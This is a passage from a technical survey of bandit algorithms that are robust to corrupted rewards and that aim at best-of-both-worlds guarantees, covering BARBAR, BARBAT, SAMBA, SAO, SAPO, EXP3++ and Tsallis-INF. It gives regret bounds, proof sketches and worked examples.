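2. In each of the N_m rounds, the learner draws arm i with probability n_i/N_m.
3. The learner estimates each arm's mean by dividing the arm's total reward in this epoch by n_i. It subtracts D_i/16 from each estimate and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best mean. The new D_i is the difference between this figure and arm i's own estimate, or 2^−m if that is larger.

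The leading arm always gets the minimum value of 2^−m, so its number of plays quadruples each epoch. In the example, the better ad gets 64λ plays in epoch 4, 256λ in epoch 5 and 1,024λ in epoch 6. The worse ad, with a gap of 0.2, gets between 25λ and 30λ in each of these epochs. Its share of the plays shrinks, but it is still played in every epoch, so its estimated reward can still rise.

Random draws also limit how much the adversary can shift the estimates within an epoch. Let C_m be the corruption in epoch m. A change to arm i's reward affects the estimate only if the learner draws arm i, which happens with probability n_i/N_m. On average, arm i's total therefore changes by at most C_m n_i/N_m, and its estimated mean, which is the total divided by n_i, changes by at most C_m/N_m. To allow for randomness in the draws, Gupta and colleagues bound the shift by 2C_m/N_m plus a term no larger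 than ordinary random error.

The number of plays n_i cancels out, so an arm the learner rarely plays is no easier to misrepresent than the others. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds, the learner plans to play arm i 100 times, and the adversary corrupts that arm's rewards by a total of 100 units over the epoch. The learner collects about one unit of false reward from the arm, which shifts its estimate by about 0.01. If the adversary could see which arm the learner had drawn before corrupting the reward, it could falsify all 100 plays and shift the estimate by as much as 1.

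This limit leads to a regret term of order KC. A shift of 2C_m/N_m can seriously mislead the learner about arm i only if Δ_i is at most a constant times C_m/N_m. In the next epoch the learner plays arm i at most about λ4^m times, which is no more than 4N_m. The regret from that arm is then at most of order

(C_m/N_m) × 4N_m, that is, of order C_m.

This can happen to all K arms at once, because the budget counts only the largest change in each round, so the total is of order KC_m. Some of the error carries over into later epochs, but its weight falls by a factor of eight per epoch while the allotments grow by at most a factor of four. The additional regret therefore at least halves with each epoch, and the sum over all epochs is of order KC.

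With probability at least 1 − δ, BARBAR's regret on clean rewards is at most of order

KC + Σ_i (log T / Δ_i) log(K log T / δ).

Here the regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms played, and Gupta and colleagues show that a similar bound holds for the realised rewards, clean or corrupted. Corruption now adds to the regret without a factor of 1/Δ. The other term gains a factor of log T because the learner starts afresh in each of up to log₂ T epochs and samples every arm again.

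Gupta and colleagues also construct an attack to show that their analysis is essentially tight. Arm 1 always has a true reward of 1, and the other arms always have a true reward of 0. In a late epoch m, almost all the plays go to arm 1, and the adversary sets its reward to 0 in every round. The total corruption C is then N_m, the length of the epoch. All arms now look the same, so the learner plays each of them λ4^m times in the next epoch. With ten arms, that epoch lasts about 40C rounds instead of 4C, and the learner spends nine tenths of it on arms with a true reward of 0. The regret is about 36C, or about 4(K − 1)C with K arms.

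Any algorithm's regret must include a term of order C, so this left a factor of K between the upper and lower bounds. Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor under extra assumptions. If the learner knows C, for example, it can use ordinary elimination and play the leading arm often enough to make every epoch longer than a constant times C. If the corruption occurs only in an initial stretch of unknown length, it is enough to restart elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. Knowing the smallest gap or the best arm's mean is also enough. Gupta and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could remove the factor without such knowledge.

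The constants in the proof are large. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 10,600. The first three epochs split the showings equally between the ads and take about 446,000 rounds. By the end, BARBAR has lost about 79,500 units without any corruption, while showing the ads at random would lose 100,000. For a budget of 300, Exp3's bound on clean rewards is only 2,265. The logarithmic bound therefore becomes useful only over much longer runs, or if the site uses a smaller λ, which the proof doesn't cover.

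### BARBAT: fixed epoch lengths

In the attack on BARBAR, one corrupted epoch makes the next one K times longer than it would have been. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, prevent this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. Their algorithm is called BARBAT, for "Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust". Epoch m has

N_m = Kλ_m 4^(m−1) rounds, rounded up.

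The learner still gives each arm about λ_m/D_i² plays, except the one with the highest average in the previous epoch, which gets all the remaining rounds.

Each BARBAT epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does. Suppose the adversary again sets the only good arm to 0 for an entire epoch. This takes C = N_m corruption, and the next epoch has at most about 4.7C rounds, so the learner loses at most about 4.7C in it, however many arms there are. BARBAR's epochs are short when the data are clean, so the adversary can corrupt a whole epoch with a small C, whereas BARBAT always makes its epochs long enough for K arms.

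The drawback is that the leading arm gets many plays and may be the wrong arm. In early epochs, a worse arm can lead by chance alone. Once 2^−m is well below the smallest gap Δ, it can lead only because of heavy corruption or an unusually large random error. Hu and Chen therefore tighten the confidence level as the epochs grow, letting the estimates fail in epoch m with probability at most 1/N_m. Such failures add at most about one unit of regret per epoch on average. Early epochs can then use a smaller λ_m, and the learner does not need to know T.

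The expected regret is at most of order

C + Σ_i log T log(KT) / Δ_i + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ) / Δ.

The last term accounts for the regret caused by wrong leaders in early epochs, and it does not grow with T. Unlike BARBAR's bound, this one is on regret averaged over runs. The constants are again large. The proof multiplies C by 2,880, so a budget of 300 gives 864,000, more than four times the greatest possible loss in the two-ad example. The result establishes how regret grows with K and C, but the bound is too large to be useful for a run of this size.

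The concurrent paper *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari et al., 2025) also removes the factor K from the corruption term. According to Hu and Chen, its algorithm also uses fixed epoch lengths but keeps the same confidence level throughout, which gives a bound of order C + K log² T / Δ. When only a few arms are close to the best, this is much weaker than a bound that uses the sum of 1/Δ_i. For example, with one best arm, one arm with a gap of 0.01 and eight with gaps of 0.5, the sum of 1/Δ_i is 116, while K/Δ is 1,000.

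Because the learner updates its probabilities only between epochs, BARBAT extends easily to settings where feedback arrives in blocks or several learners share the work. Hu and Chen give bounds for four such extensions, stated here without the terms that do not grow with T or C:

- **Several agents.** V agents play the same bandit and exchange totals at the end of each epoch. Each agent's regret is of order C/V + Σ_i log² T / (VΔ_i), and the agents send only about V log(VT) messages in total.
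- **Graph feedback.** Playing one arm also reveals the rewards of its neighbours in a known graph. The corruption term stays at C, and the sum runs over a limited set of arms with the smallest gaps. The size of this set depends on how many arms the graph can contain with no links between them.
- **Choosing d arms at once.** The learner plays d arms per round and sees each of their rewards. The regret is of order dC + Σ_i log² T / Δ_i, with gaps measured from the d-th best arm.
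- **Batches.** The learner sees its rewards only at the end of each of L batches, as in a clinical trial run in waves. With a million rounds and five batches, the bound multiplies C by about 5.6 and the terms with gaps by 1,000. Hu and Chen's lower bound for batches fixed in advance is only about 16(K + C^0.8), so the best rate is still unknown when there are few batches.

Hu and Chen tested three of these extensions over 50,000 rounds, with 12 or 16 arms and a corruption of 2,000 or 5,000, averaging 50 runs. With ten cooperating agents, BARBAT had lower regret per agent than DRAA, another cooperative method, and its regret rose least when the corruption increased. It also had lower regret than BARBAR and a follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) method, but the agents running those two methods didn't share data, which explains part of the advantage. BARBAT also had the lowest regret in the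 tests with graph feedback and with three or four arms chosen per round, where it was compared mostly with FTRL methods. FTRL methods, covered in a later section, usually have to solve an optimization problem in every round.

### SAMBA: recovering by small steps

BARBAR and BARBAT limit the effect of old corruption by discarding data after each epoch. SAMBA, the stochastic approximation Markov bandit algorithm, keeps no averages. It is a *policy gradient* method, which means it directly adjusts the probability of choosing each arm in a direction that tends to raise the expected reward. Walton and Denisov introduced it for ordinary stochastic bandits in 2023. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) showed that the same algorithm withstands corruption without modification.

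The learner starts with equal probabilities p_i and calls the arm with the highest probability the leader. After each round it makes one of two updates, where R is the reward it saw and α is a step size:

- If it played the leader, it lowers every other arm's probability by α p_i² R / p_leader.
- If it played another arm i, it raises that arm's probability by α p_i R.

The leader gets the remaining probability. Suppose the better ad leads with probability 0.9 and α is 0.05. A click on the worse ad raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.105, while a click on the better ad lowers it by only 0.00056. But the better ad is shown much more often, so the worse ad's probability falls by 0.0001 per round on average. In general, the expected change for an arm other than the leader is α p_i² times the difference between its mean and the leader's mean. When the best arm leads, a worse arm's probability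 shrinks roughly like 1/(αΔ_i t), and summing this over T rounds gives the logarithm in the regret bound.

A false reward enters the calculation once, in the round when the learner sees it. If the adversary changes the expected rewards by c in one round while the best arm leads, it raises a worse arm's expected probability by at most 2αcp_i². This is tiny when the arm is already rare. Liu and colleagues show that the probabilities return to their earlier level after at most about 4c/Δ further rounds on average. For the two ads, a full unit of corruption takes about 20 rounds to undo. When the best arm does not lead, the recovery time is again proportional to the corruption. Altogether, the expected regret on clean rewards is of order

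K log T / Δ + C/Δ.

SAMBA's bound has one fewer logarithm than BARBAT's. BARBAR and BARBAT must play every arm enough in each epoch to estimate its mean reliably, whereas SAMBA needs only the right average drift. But the corruption term again contains 1/Δ. Liu and colleagues call the result asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant.

The table compares the bounds, with all constants dropped, for ten arms over a million rounds. Nine of the arms have a gap of 0.1, so no learner can lose more than 100,000 in expectation.

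| Algorithm | No corruption | C = 100 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer race (pseudo-regret) | 20,000 | above 100,000 | above 100,000 |
| BARBAR | 23,400 | 24,400 | 73,400 |
| BARBAT | 21,100 | 21,200 | 26,100 |
| SAMBA | 1,380 | 2,380 | 51,400 |

SAMBA's bound is by far the smallest when there is little corruption, but BARBAT's is smaller when there is a lot. SAMBA does not need to know C, but it does need information that the other three do not. Its theorem requires a single best arm and a step size α below Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's mean and Δ is the smallest gap. A learner that does not know Δ cannot be sure that its α is small enough, and a very small α slows learning.

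In simulations, the theorem's condition seems to matter less than this suggests. Liu and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds with α = 0.05 and nine arms whose means were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The theorem allows α up to 0.125 in this case. They tried four patterns of corruption with budgets up to 5,000, and SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, although its lead shrank as the corruption grew. They then varied the number of arms, with a corruption of 3,000 concentrated in the middle of the run:

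| Algorithm | Regret with 6 arms | Regret with 10 arms | Regret with 30 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 1,055 | 3,534 |
| Fast-slow race | 1,474 | 3,520 | 12,661 |
| BARBAR | 2,011 | 3,599 | 10,696 |
| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 6,285 | 14,644 |
| Online mirror descent | 2,038 | 3,323 | 10,189 |

With thirty arms spread between 0 and 1, the best two typically differ by about 0.03, so the theorem would require α below roughly 0.035. SAMBA therefore probably did well here outside the range its proof covers. BARBAR's proof doesn't cover its results either. With six arms and the λ from the theorem, BARBAR's first epoch alone would take more than 40,000 rounds of equal sampling and add far more than 2,011 units of regret, so the simulations must have used a smaller constant.

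CBARBAR is a variant of BARBAR that Xu and Li published in 2021. Liu and colleagues credit it with a bound of order C + Σ_i log² T / Δ_i, so CBARBAR may have removed the factor K from the corruption term several years before BARBAT did. Despite its better bound, CBARBAR did worse than BARBAR for five of the six numbers of arms tested. In experiments of this size, constants and the pattern of corruption evidently matter more than a factor of K in a worst-case guarantee.

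The running times differ even more than the regrets. A single run took 0.7 seconds for BARBAR, 2.3 seconds for SAMBA and 1,733 seconds for online mirror descent, which is closely related to FTRL and solved an optimization problem in each round.

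## Testing for an adversary, and what no algorithm can guarantee

The algorithms of the previous section guarantee little when corruption is heavy, while Exp3's guarantee is no better when there is none.

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could do well in both regimes without being told which one holds. Such an algorithm would have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the adversarial regime, and regret that grows only as a power of log T in the stochastic regime. UCB fails the adversarial requirement, and the original Exp3 fails the stochastic one because it reserves a share of rounds for uniform exploration, which gives it regret of order √T even when the rewards are random.

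The learner must keep sampling the arms that look bad, in case an adversary has made them look worse than they are. This is difficult because, as Bubeck (2019) notes in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a learner with the best stochastic rate can sample each bad arm only about log T times.

### SAO: one failed test is enough

Bubeck and Slivkins answered their question with an algorithm called SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal). It starts by assuming that the rewards are random, keeps testing this assumption, and switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm if a test fails. They first explain a version for two arms and an oblivious opponent, which has three phases:

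1. **Exploration.** The learner plays each arm with probability 1/2 and estimates both averages by importance weighting. The phase ends when the estimates differ by at least 24c/√t, where t is the current round and c = 12 log T. Call the length of this phase τ and the leading arm arm 1.
2. **Exploitation.** In round t, the learner plays arm 2 with probability τ/(2t) and arm 1 otherwise. It runs its tests after every round.
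3. **Adversarial phase.** After the first failed test, the learner uses Exp3.P for all remaining rounds.

One test compares two estimates of an arm's average reward. The first is the plain average of the rewards the learner saw. The second is the importance-weighted average, which estimates the average reward the arm would have given if the learner had played it in every round. When rewards are random, both are close to the arm's mean.

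An arm's importance-weighted and plain average rewards can differ widely when rewards change over time. Suppose exploration lasts 10,000 rounds and arm 2's mean rises from 0.4 to 0.8 at round 100,000. By round 1,000,000, the importance-weighted average is about 0.76, because the mean has been 0.8 for nine tenths of the rounds. The plain average is only about 0.56, because the learner played arm 2 much more often early on. SAO allows a difference of up to 6c/√t for arm 1 and 6c/√τ for arm 2, which it plays less often.

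The other test requires arm 1's estimated lead to stay between 8c/√τ and 40c/√τ. If the lead falls below this range, arm 2 may be the better arm. If it rises above the range, the occasional plays of arm 2 may add too much regret.

These tests limit the regret even if an adversary sets the rewards. While they pass, arm 1 has the higher total reward with high probability, so we only need to compare the learner with arm 1. When the learner plays arm 1, its average reward is at most order c/√t below that arm's overall average, which adds at most order c√t to the regret over t rounds. It plays arm 2 at most order τ log T times and loses at most order c/√τ each time, which adds at most order c√τ log T. Since c is of order log T, the total is at most order √T (log T)². Exp3.P then adds regret of order √T, up to logarithms.

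In the stochastic regime, exploration lasts for order (log T)²/Δ² rounds. The later checks on arm 2 multiply the number of plays by up to log T, and each play costs Δ, so the regret is of order (log T)³/Δ. The full version of SAO handles K arms and adaptive opponents. It deactivates arms one at a time and improves the bounds to

- K log K (log T)² / Δ in the stochastic regime, and
- log K (log T)^(3/2) √(KT) in the adversarial regime.

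Similar bounds hold for individual runs with high probability. Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution a theoretical proof of concept, and its large constants make it impractical in the earlier example of two ads and a million visitors. Full SAO would show both ads equally often for about 400,000 rounds. Its total regret would be about 76,000, compared with 276 for ordinary elimination and 100,000 for showing the ads at random.

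### SAPO: many weak tests

SAO's stochastic bound has one more logarithmic factor than UCB's. Auer and Chiang's algorithm, SAPO (Stochastic and Adversarial Pseudo-Optimal), avoids this extra factor, but its adversarial guarantee is only for pseudo-regret.

The extra logarithm comes from making every test reliable. A discarded arm may improve at any time, so the learner has to check it over both short and long periods. If each period is twice as long as the one before, there are about log T periods. A learner with the best stochastic rate can play the arm only about log T/Δ² times in total, or about 1/Δ² times per period. With so few plays, the random error in the average is about as large as the gap Δ, so each test has a constant probability of being wrong. Reducing this probability to 1/T would take log T/Δ² plays per period and (log T)²/Δ² in total.

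The learner cannot act on a single alarm, because a false alarm that led to a permanent switch would add regret of order √T. If this happened in even 1 percent of runs, the average regret would no longer be logarithmic.

SAPO is an elimination algorithm that continues to test discarded arms. When it discards an arm, it records the arm's average reward m and an estimate D of its gap. It then tests the arm in phases. In a phase of planned length L, it plays the arm with probability proportional to 1/L, so the expected number of plays in a full phase is about 1,300/D², whatever the value of L. It raises an alarm if, over some stretch of the phase, the arm's total observed reward exceeds m times the number of plays in that stretch by more than D/10 times the expected number of plays in a full phase.

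- If there is no alarm, the next phase is twice as long.
- If there is an alarm, the phase ends immediately and the next one is half as long, down to a minimum of about 1,300K/D² rounds.
- After about 15 log(T/δ) alarms for the same arm, the learner switches permanently to Exp3.P. Here δ is the allowed failure probability.

Auer and Chiang show that an arm with random rewards causes an alarm in at most 21 percent of phases. Since each alarm halves the phase length and each quiet phase doubles it, a switch requires alarms in nearly half of all phases. This happens with probability of order 1/T when δ is constant. Two simpler tests can also trigger a switch immediately. One checks whether the estimates for active arms remain consistent over time, and the other checks whether the learner's total reward is much lower than expected.

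In the adversarial regime, a discarded arm may be the better one for some time because the learner waits for so many alarms before switching. The proof offsets this loss with negative regret from earlier phases. While arm i's reward is no higher than its recorded average, the learner outperforms it by at least D per round, or DL over a full phase of length L. If the arm then improves, a test misses a substantial increase with probability at most 1/25. The arm's expected cumulative excess over its recorded average is therefore only about 0.21DL in a phase of length L. Even in the next phase, which is twice as long, the excess is about 0.42DL, less than the DL the learner has already gained.

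SAPO's stochastic pseudo-regret is of order Σ_i log T / Δ_i, the same as UCB's. Its adversarial pseudo-regret is at most of order K√(T log T), even against an adaptive opponent. Auer and Chiang note that a better analysis reduces the factor K to √K. Its constants are even less practical than SAO's. With a gap of 0.2, the learner would have to show the worse ad more than 40 million times before discarding it.

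### Why expected regret needs the extra logarithm

Auer and Chiang also proved that SAPO's adversarial guarantee cannot be extended from pseudo-regret to expected regret against adaptive opponents. Suppose a learner's pseudo-regret is at most A(log T)^β, for some constant A and some β < 2, on every stochastic problem with two arms and a gap of 1/8. Choose any α < 1 and any ε > 0. Then for large enough T:

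- There is an oblivious adversary against which the learner's regret is at least T^α/8 − 4√(T log T) with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T².
- There is an adaptive adversary against which its expected regret is at least T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T).

With α close to 1 and ε close to 0, both amounts are far above √T.

The proof starts with a stochastic problem in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. It divides the rounds into phases of length T^α, 3T^α, 9T^α and so on, so the number of complete phases is of order log T. For example, a million rounds with α = 2/3 contain phases of 10,000, 30,000, 90,000 and 270,000 rounds, followed by an incomplete phase.

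Each play of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner can play it at most 8A(log T)^β times on average. There are order log T phases, so in at least one of them the expected number of plays of arm 2 is at most some B of order (log T)^(β−1). The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can identify that phase in advance. From the start of that phase, it raises arm 2's mean from 3/8 to 5/8, which makes arm 2 the better arm.

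The learner can notice the change only by playing arm 2. On the original problem, it plays arm 2 at most 4B times in this phase with probability at least 3/4. A few observations do little to distinguish a mean of 3/8 from one of 5/8, so the learner may well behave the same way after the change. Auer and Chiang show that it still plays arm 2 at most 4B times with probability at least e^(−B)/16.

The size of B explains why (log T)² is the threshold. If the learner's stochastic regret is of order log T, then B is a constant, and so is the chance of missing the change. If the regret is of order (log T)^β with β between 1 and 2, B grows more slowly than log T, so e^(−B) eventually exceeds T^(−ε) for every ε > 0. If the regret is of order (log T)², B is of order log T and the chance of a miss can shrink as a power of T, so the argument no longer works.

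Suppose the change comes at the start of the third phase in the example. Arm 2 is then 40,000/8 = 5,000 behind arm 1. Over the phase's 90,000 rounds, it gains 11,250 on arm 1 and ends 6,250 ahead. A learner that plays arm 1 in almost every round therefore ends about 6,250 behind arm 2, and it cannot catch up later because arm 2 remains the better arm. The phases triple in length so that the gain in one phase outweighs the deficit from all earlier phases.

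SAPO's pseudo-regret can remain small because negative regret in some runs offsets the positive regret in runs where the learner misses the change. If the learner switches to arm 2 at the start of the third phase, its regret against arm 2 is −5,000. If it misses the change for the whole phase and then switches, its regret is +6,250. The average is negative if it misses the change in fewer than 44 percent of runs.

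The adaptive adversary removes this advantage. If the learner plays arm 2 more than 4B times during the critical phase, the adversary returns arm 2's mean to 3/8 for all remaining rounds, so the learner gains almost nothing from noticing the change.

The table shows which combinations of guarantees are possible. The adversarial guarantee is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

| Stochastic pseudo-regret | Type of adversarial guarantee | Possible? |
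|---|---|---|
| log T | Pseudo-regret, adaptive adversary | Yes, SAPO |
| log T | Expected regret, oblivious adversary | Yes, SAPO |
| (log T)^β with β < 2 | Regret with probability 1 − 1/T, oblivious adversary | No |
| (log T)^β with β < 2 | Expected regret, adaptive adversary | No |
| (log T)² | Regret with probability 1 − 1/T, adaptive adversary | Yes, SAO |

SAO's stronger adversarial guarantee therefore requires its second logarithm. The theorem does not automatically apply to other definitions of regret. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which studies learners that choose combinations of arms, notes that the benchmark, the type of adversary and the rates would all have to match for it to apply. Lykouris and colleagues adapted the proof to corruption budgets, as a later section explains.

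### EXP3++: more exploration in an adversarial algorithm

EXP3++, Seldin and Slivkins's extension of Exp3, starts from the adversarial guarantee instead of the stochastic one. It doesn't test for an adversary and never switches algorithms.

In each round t, EXP3++ computes the usual Exp3 probabilities and then reserves a small extra probability for each arm, which can vary between arms but never exceeds ½√(log K / (tK)). Over T rounds and K arms, this extra exploration adds at most √(KT log K) to the regret, which is no more than the order of Exp3's bound. The adversarial regret bound for EXP3++ is 4√(KT log K), twice that of Exp3 according to Seldin and Lugosi, and it holds for any choice of extra probabilities within the limit.

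The learner can therefore use them to estimate gaps. The 2017 version forms confidence intervals from the plain averages of the observed losses. It takes a cautious estimate D of each arm's gap and sets the extra probability to 256 log t / (tD²), unless this exceeds the limit, so an arm that looks much worse than the best one gets very little exploration. Adding these probabilities over T rounds gives order (log T)²/Δ_i² plays of arm i, and hence regret of order (log T)²/Δ_i.

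The original version estimated gaps from importance-weighted losses, which vary much more, so it needed more exploration. Its stochastic bound was of order (log T)³/Δ_i plus a constant of order Δe^(1/Δ²), which is about 14 billion for a gap of 0.2. Seldin and Lugosi replaced that constant with a term of order K/Δ³ for each worse arm, up to logarithms. In the example with two ads, their analysis of the gap estimates still applies only after about 770 million rounds, though the adversarial bound holds from the start.

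EXP3++ also does not need T as an input. SAO and SAPO do, because a false switch is permanent and their thresholds must make one unlikely over the whole run. If T is unknown, the learner can restart SAPO with a doubled value of T each time the number of rounds reaches the current value. But each of the roughly log T restarts adds logarithmic regret, so the total is of order (log T)²/Δ_i, the same as for EXP3++.

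In the adversarial regime, however, EXP3++ has a guarantee only for expected regret against oblivious opponents, not a high-probability one, so Auer and Chiang's theorem does not explain its second logarithm. Zimmert and Seldin later removed this logarithm with an FTRL method, which the next section covers.

### Identifying the best arm

In *best-arm identification*, the rewards during learning do not matter. The learner recommends one arm after T rounds and tries to minimize the probability of recommending the wrong one. For example, a website might test ten designs for a month and then choose one permanently. In the adversarial regime, the best arm is the one with the highest total reward over all T rounds.

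*Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) shows that no learner can in general achieve the best error rates for both adversarial and random rewards. If an adversary has fixed the rewards in advance, choosing arms uniformly at random is nearly optimal. With random rewards, it is better to rule out poor arms early and concentrate on those closest to the best.

The error probability falls roughly like exp(−T/H), up to constants and logarithms, where H measures how difficult the problem is. Rank the arms from best to worst, and let Δ_k be the gap of the k-th best arm, so that Δ_2 = Δ is the smallest gap. There are three measures of difficulty:

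- H_SR = max over k ≥ 2 of k/Δ_k², for algorithms designed for random rewards.
- H_UNIF = K/Δ², for uniform play.
- H_BOB = (1/Δ) × max over k ≥ 2 of k/Δ_k, for learners that must also withstand an adversary.

H_BOB always lies between the other two. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated all three for several sets of arms:

| Arms | H_SR | H_BOB | H_UNIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 arms, all worse arms with a gap of 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
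| 15 arms with evenly spaced means | 3,200 | 3,200 | 24,000 |
| 20 arms, one with a gap of 0.02 and 18 with a gap of 0.13 | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
| 100 arms with gaps proportional to √k | 3,200 | 22,627 | 160,000 |

Protecting against an adversary does not increase the difficulty when the means are evenly spaced. In the last case, it increases the difficulty by a factor of seven, and in general this factor can grow with √K.

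The impossibility proof resembles Auer and Chiang's. It compares a stochastic and an adversarial environment that differ only in the early rewards of one arm, j. In the stochastic environment, arm j is the best arm, with a mean slightly above 1/2. In the adversarial environment, arm j starts out clearly worse than arm 1 and later rises to that same mean. Its poor start outweighs its later advantage, so arm 1 has the higher total reward.

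In those early rounds, the learner does not yet know which arms to focus on, so the proof can use an arm j that the learner rarely plays then. If the learner almost always recommends arm j in the stochastic environment, it will also often recommend it in the adversarial environment, where arm j is the wrong answer. More precisely, if T is large enough and the learner's error in the stochastic environment is at most exp(−2048T/H_BOB)/64, there is a fixed sequence of rewards for which its error is at least 1/16. The October 2026 version corrects errors in earlier proofs of this result.

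Their compromise algorithm, P1 (short for ProbabilityONE), needs no tests or parameters. In every round, it ranks the arms by estimated total reward and plays the kth arm with probability proportional to 1/k. With 100 arms, it plays the top-ranked arm 19 percent of the time and the last arm 0.19 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent each under uniform play. This gives more accurate estimates for the leading arms while still sampling all the others.

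Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that P1's error in the stochastic regime falls at the rate set by H_BOB, up to a factor of order (log K)² in the exponent. Against an oblivious adversary, its error matches that of uniform play up to a factor of order log K in the exponent. They tested P1 only on random rewards, where its error rates differed from those of the other methods largely in line with the differences between the three measures.

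### What a permanent switch costs

SAO and SAPO are designed for good regret when the rewards are entirely random or entirely adversarial. A few false rewards among millions of genuine ones can cause them to switch to treating all later rewards as adversarial.

An adversary can trigger SAPO's alarms with little corruption. Raising a discarded arm's reward by slightly more than D/10 per round for one phase causes an alarm. The shortest phase has about 1,300K/D² rounds, so an alarm in that phase takes about 130K/D units of corruption. If the adversary starts as soon as the learner discards the arm, every phase stays at the shortest length. Causing about 15 log(T/δ) alarms then takes total corruption of order K log T/Δ when δ is 1/T.

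The learner then uses Exp3.P for the rest of the run, even if every later reward is genuine. Exp3.P continues to explore all arms at a rate of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so its regret is at least of order √T for a fixed gap. A logarithmic amount of corruption therefore raises the regret from logarithmic to order √T. For BARBAR, the same corruption adds regret of order K² log T/Δ, which is still logarithmic in T.

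Lykouris and colleagues developed the corruption budget partly because existing best-of-both-worlds analyses did not cover rewards that were almost stochastic. Gupta and colleagues claim more broadly that best-of-both-worlds algorithms in general treat such rewards as fully adversarial. That is true of algorithms with a permanent switch, but Seldin and Slivkins's earlier result for EXP3++ under moderate contamination is a counterexample to the general claim.

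## One update rule for both regimes: Tsallis-INF and the self-bounding argument

SAO and SAPO change algorithms after a failed test, and EXP3++ adds exploration based on estimated gaps. Tsallis-INF, the algorithm of Zimmert and Seldin, instead applies the same formula in every round and does not need to know T. Its pseudo-regret is within a constant factor of the best possible in both regimes, which settles the question Bubeck and Slivkins raised in 2012. This does not contradict Auer and Chiang's impossibility theorem, because the adversarial guarantee is for pseudo-regret only.

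### Follow the regularized leader

The most direct way to use loss estimates is to play the arm with the lowest estimated total so far. This rule, *follow the leader*, is as predictable as UCB. *Follow the regularized leader* (FTRL) adds a penalty for concentrating on a few arms. In round t, the learner chooses the probabilities w_1, …, w_K that minimize

Σ_i w_i L_i + Ψ(w)/η_t.

Here L_i is the total loss of arm i, estimated by importance weighting as in Exp3. The first term favours arms with low estimated losses. The second term favours an even spread, because the *regularizer* Ψ is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. A larger learning rate η_t gives the second term less weight.

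Exp3 is the special case in which Ψ is the negative entropy, Σ w_i log w_i. Tsallis-INF instead uses Ψ(w) = −4 Σ √w_i, a version of Tsallis entropy, which is a family of functions built from powers of w_i. Here the power is 1/2. Audibert and Bubeck had used this power in 2009 to reach the adversarial rate of √(KT). Zimmert and Seldin proved that, with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the algorithm also has logarithmic regret in the stochastic regime.

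At the minimum, moving a little probability from one arm to another makes no difference, so L_i − 2/(η_t √w_i) has the same value x for every arm. Solving for w_i gives

w_i = 4 / (η_t (L_i − x))².

The learner chooses x below every L_i so that the probabilities sum to 1. With the learning rate η_t = 2/√t, the formula becomes w_i = t/(L_i − x)².

Suppose that three arms have estimated total losses of 1,500, 1,570 and 1,640 in round 3,600. Then x is 1,430, the differences L_i − x are 70, 140 and 210, and the probabilities are

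3,600/4,900 ≈ 0.735, 3,600/19,600 ≈ 0.184 and 3,600/44,100 ≈ 0.082.

The only unknown is x, so the learner does not need a general optimization routine. Zimmert and Seldin find x by Newton's method, starting from its value in the previous round, and a few steps are enough. If all three totals rise by the same amount, so does x, and the probabilities stay the same.

Zimmert and Seldin also analyse a less noisy loss estimate. For an arm with probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.6, ordinary importance weighting gives an estimate of 3 if the learner plays the arm and 0 otherwise. The alternative subtracts 1/2 from the loss, applies importance weighting to the difference, and then adds 1/2 back. This gives 0.1/0.2 + 0.5 = 1 if the learner plays the arm and 0.5 otherwise, which still averages 0.6 but varies much less. The learner uses this version only for arms with a probability of at least η_t², because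 the estimates for rarer arms could be too far below zero for the proof to work.

### Why the square root works

In the stochastic regime, the estimated total of a worse arm i exceeds that of the best arm by about Δ_i t after t rounds. The best arm has a probability near 1, so x is only about √t below its total, which is small by comparison. The formula therefore gives

w_i ≈ t/(Δ_i t)² = 1/(Δ_i² t).

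Over T rounds, this adds up to about log T/Δ_i² plays of arm i, or about log T/Δ_i of regret. This is the best possible order, and the learner achieves it without estimating Δ_i.

Other powers do not have this property. If the regularizer uses the power α instead of 1/2, the probability of a worse arm is roughly (η_t Δ_i t)^(−1/(1−α)). For this to equal 1/(Δ_i² t), the learning rate must be

η_t = t^(−α) × Δ_i^(1−2α).

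The gap disappears from this expression only when α is 1/2. The learning rate is then 1/√t, which is also the right rate for the adversarial regime.

The two best-known alternatives are entropy (α = 1) and the *log barrier* −Σ log w_i (α = 0). The table shows the probability of showing the worse of two ads in round 1,000,000 under each regularizer, if the gap is 0.2 and the worse ad's estimated total is exactly 200,000 higher. Each regularizer has a learning rate suited to the adversarial regime.

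| Regularizer | Probability of an arm whose total is d higher, roughly | Probability of the worse ad |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (Exp3) | exp(−ηd) | less than 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Square root (Tsallis-INF) | 4/(ηd)² | 0.000025 |
| Log barrier | 1/(ηd) | 0.0013 |

The target exploration rate, 1/(Δ² t), is 0.000025. With entropy, the learner explores so little that it might never correct misleading early estimates. With the log barrier, it explores at about fifty times the target rate, and its regret grows roughly like √T.

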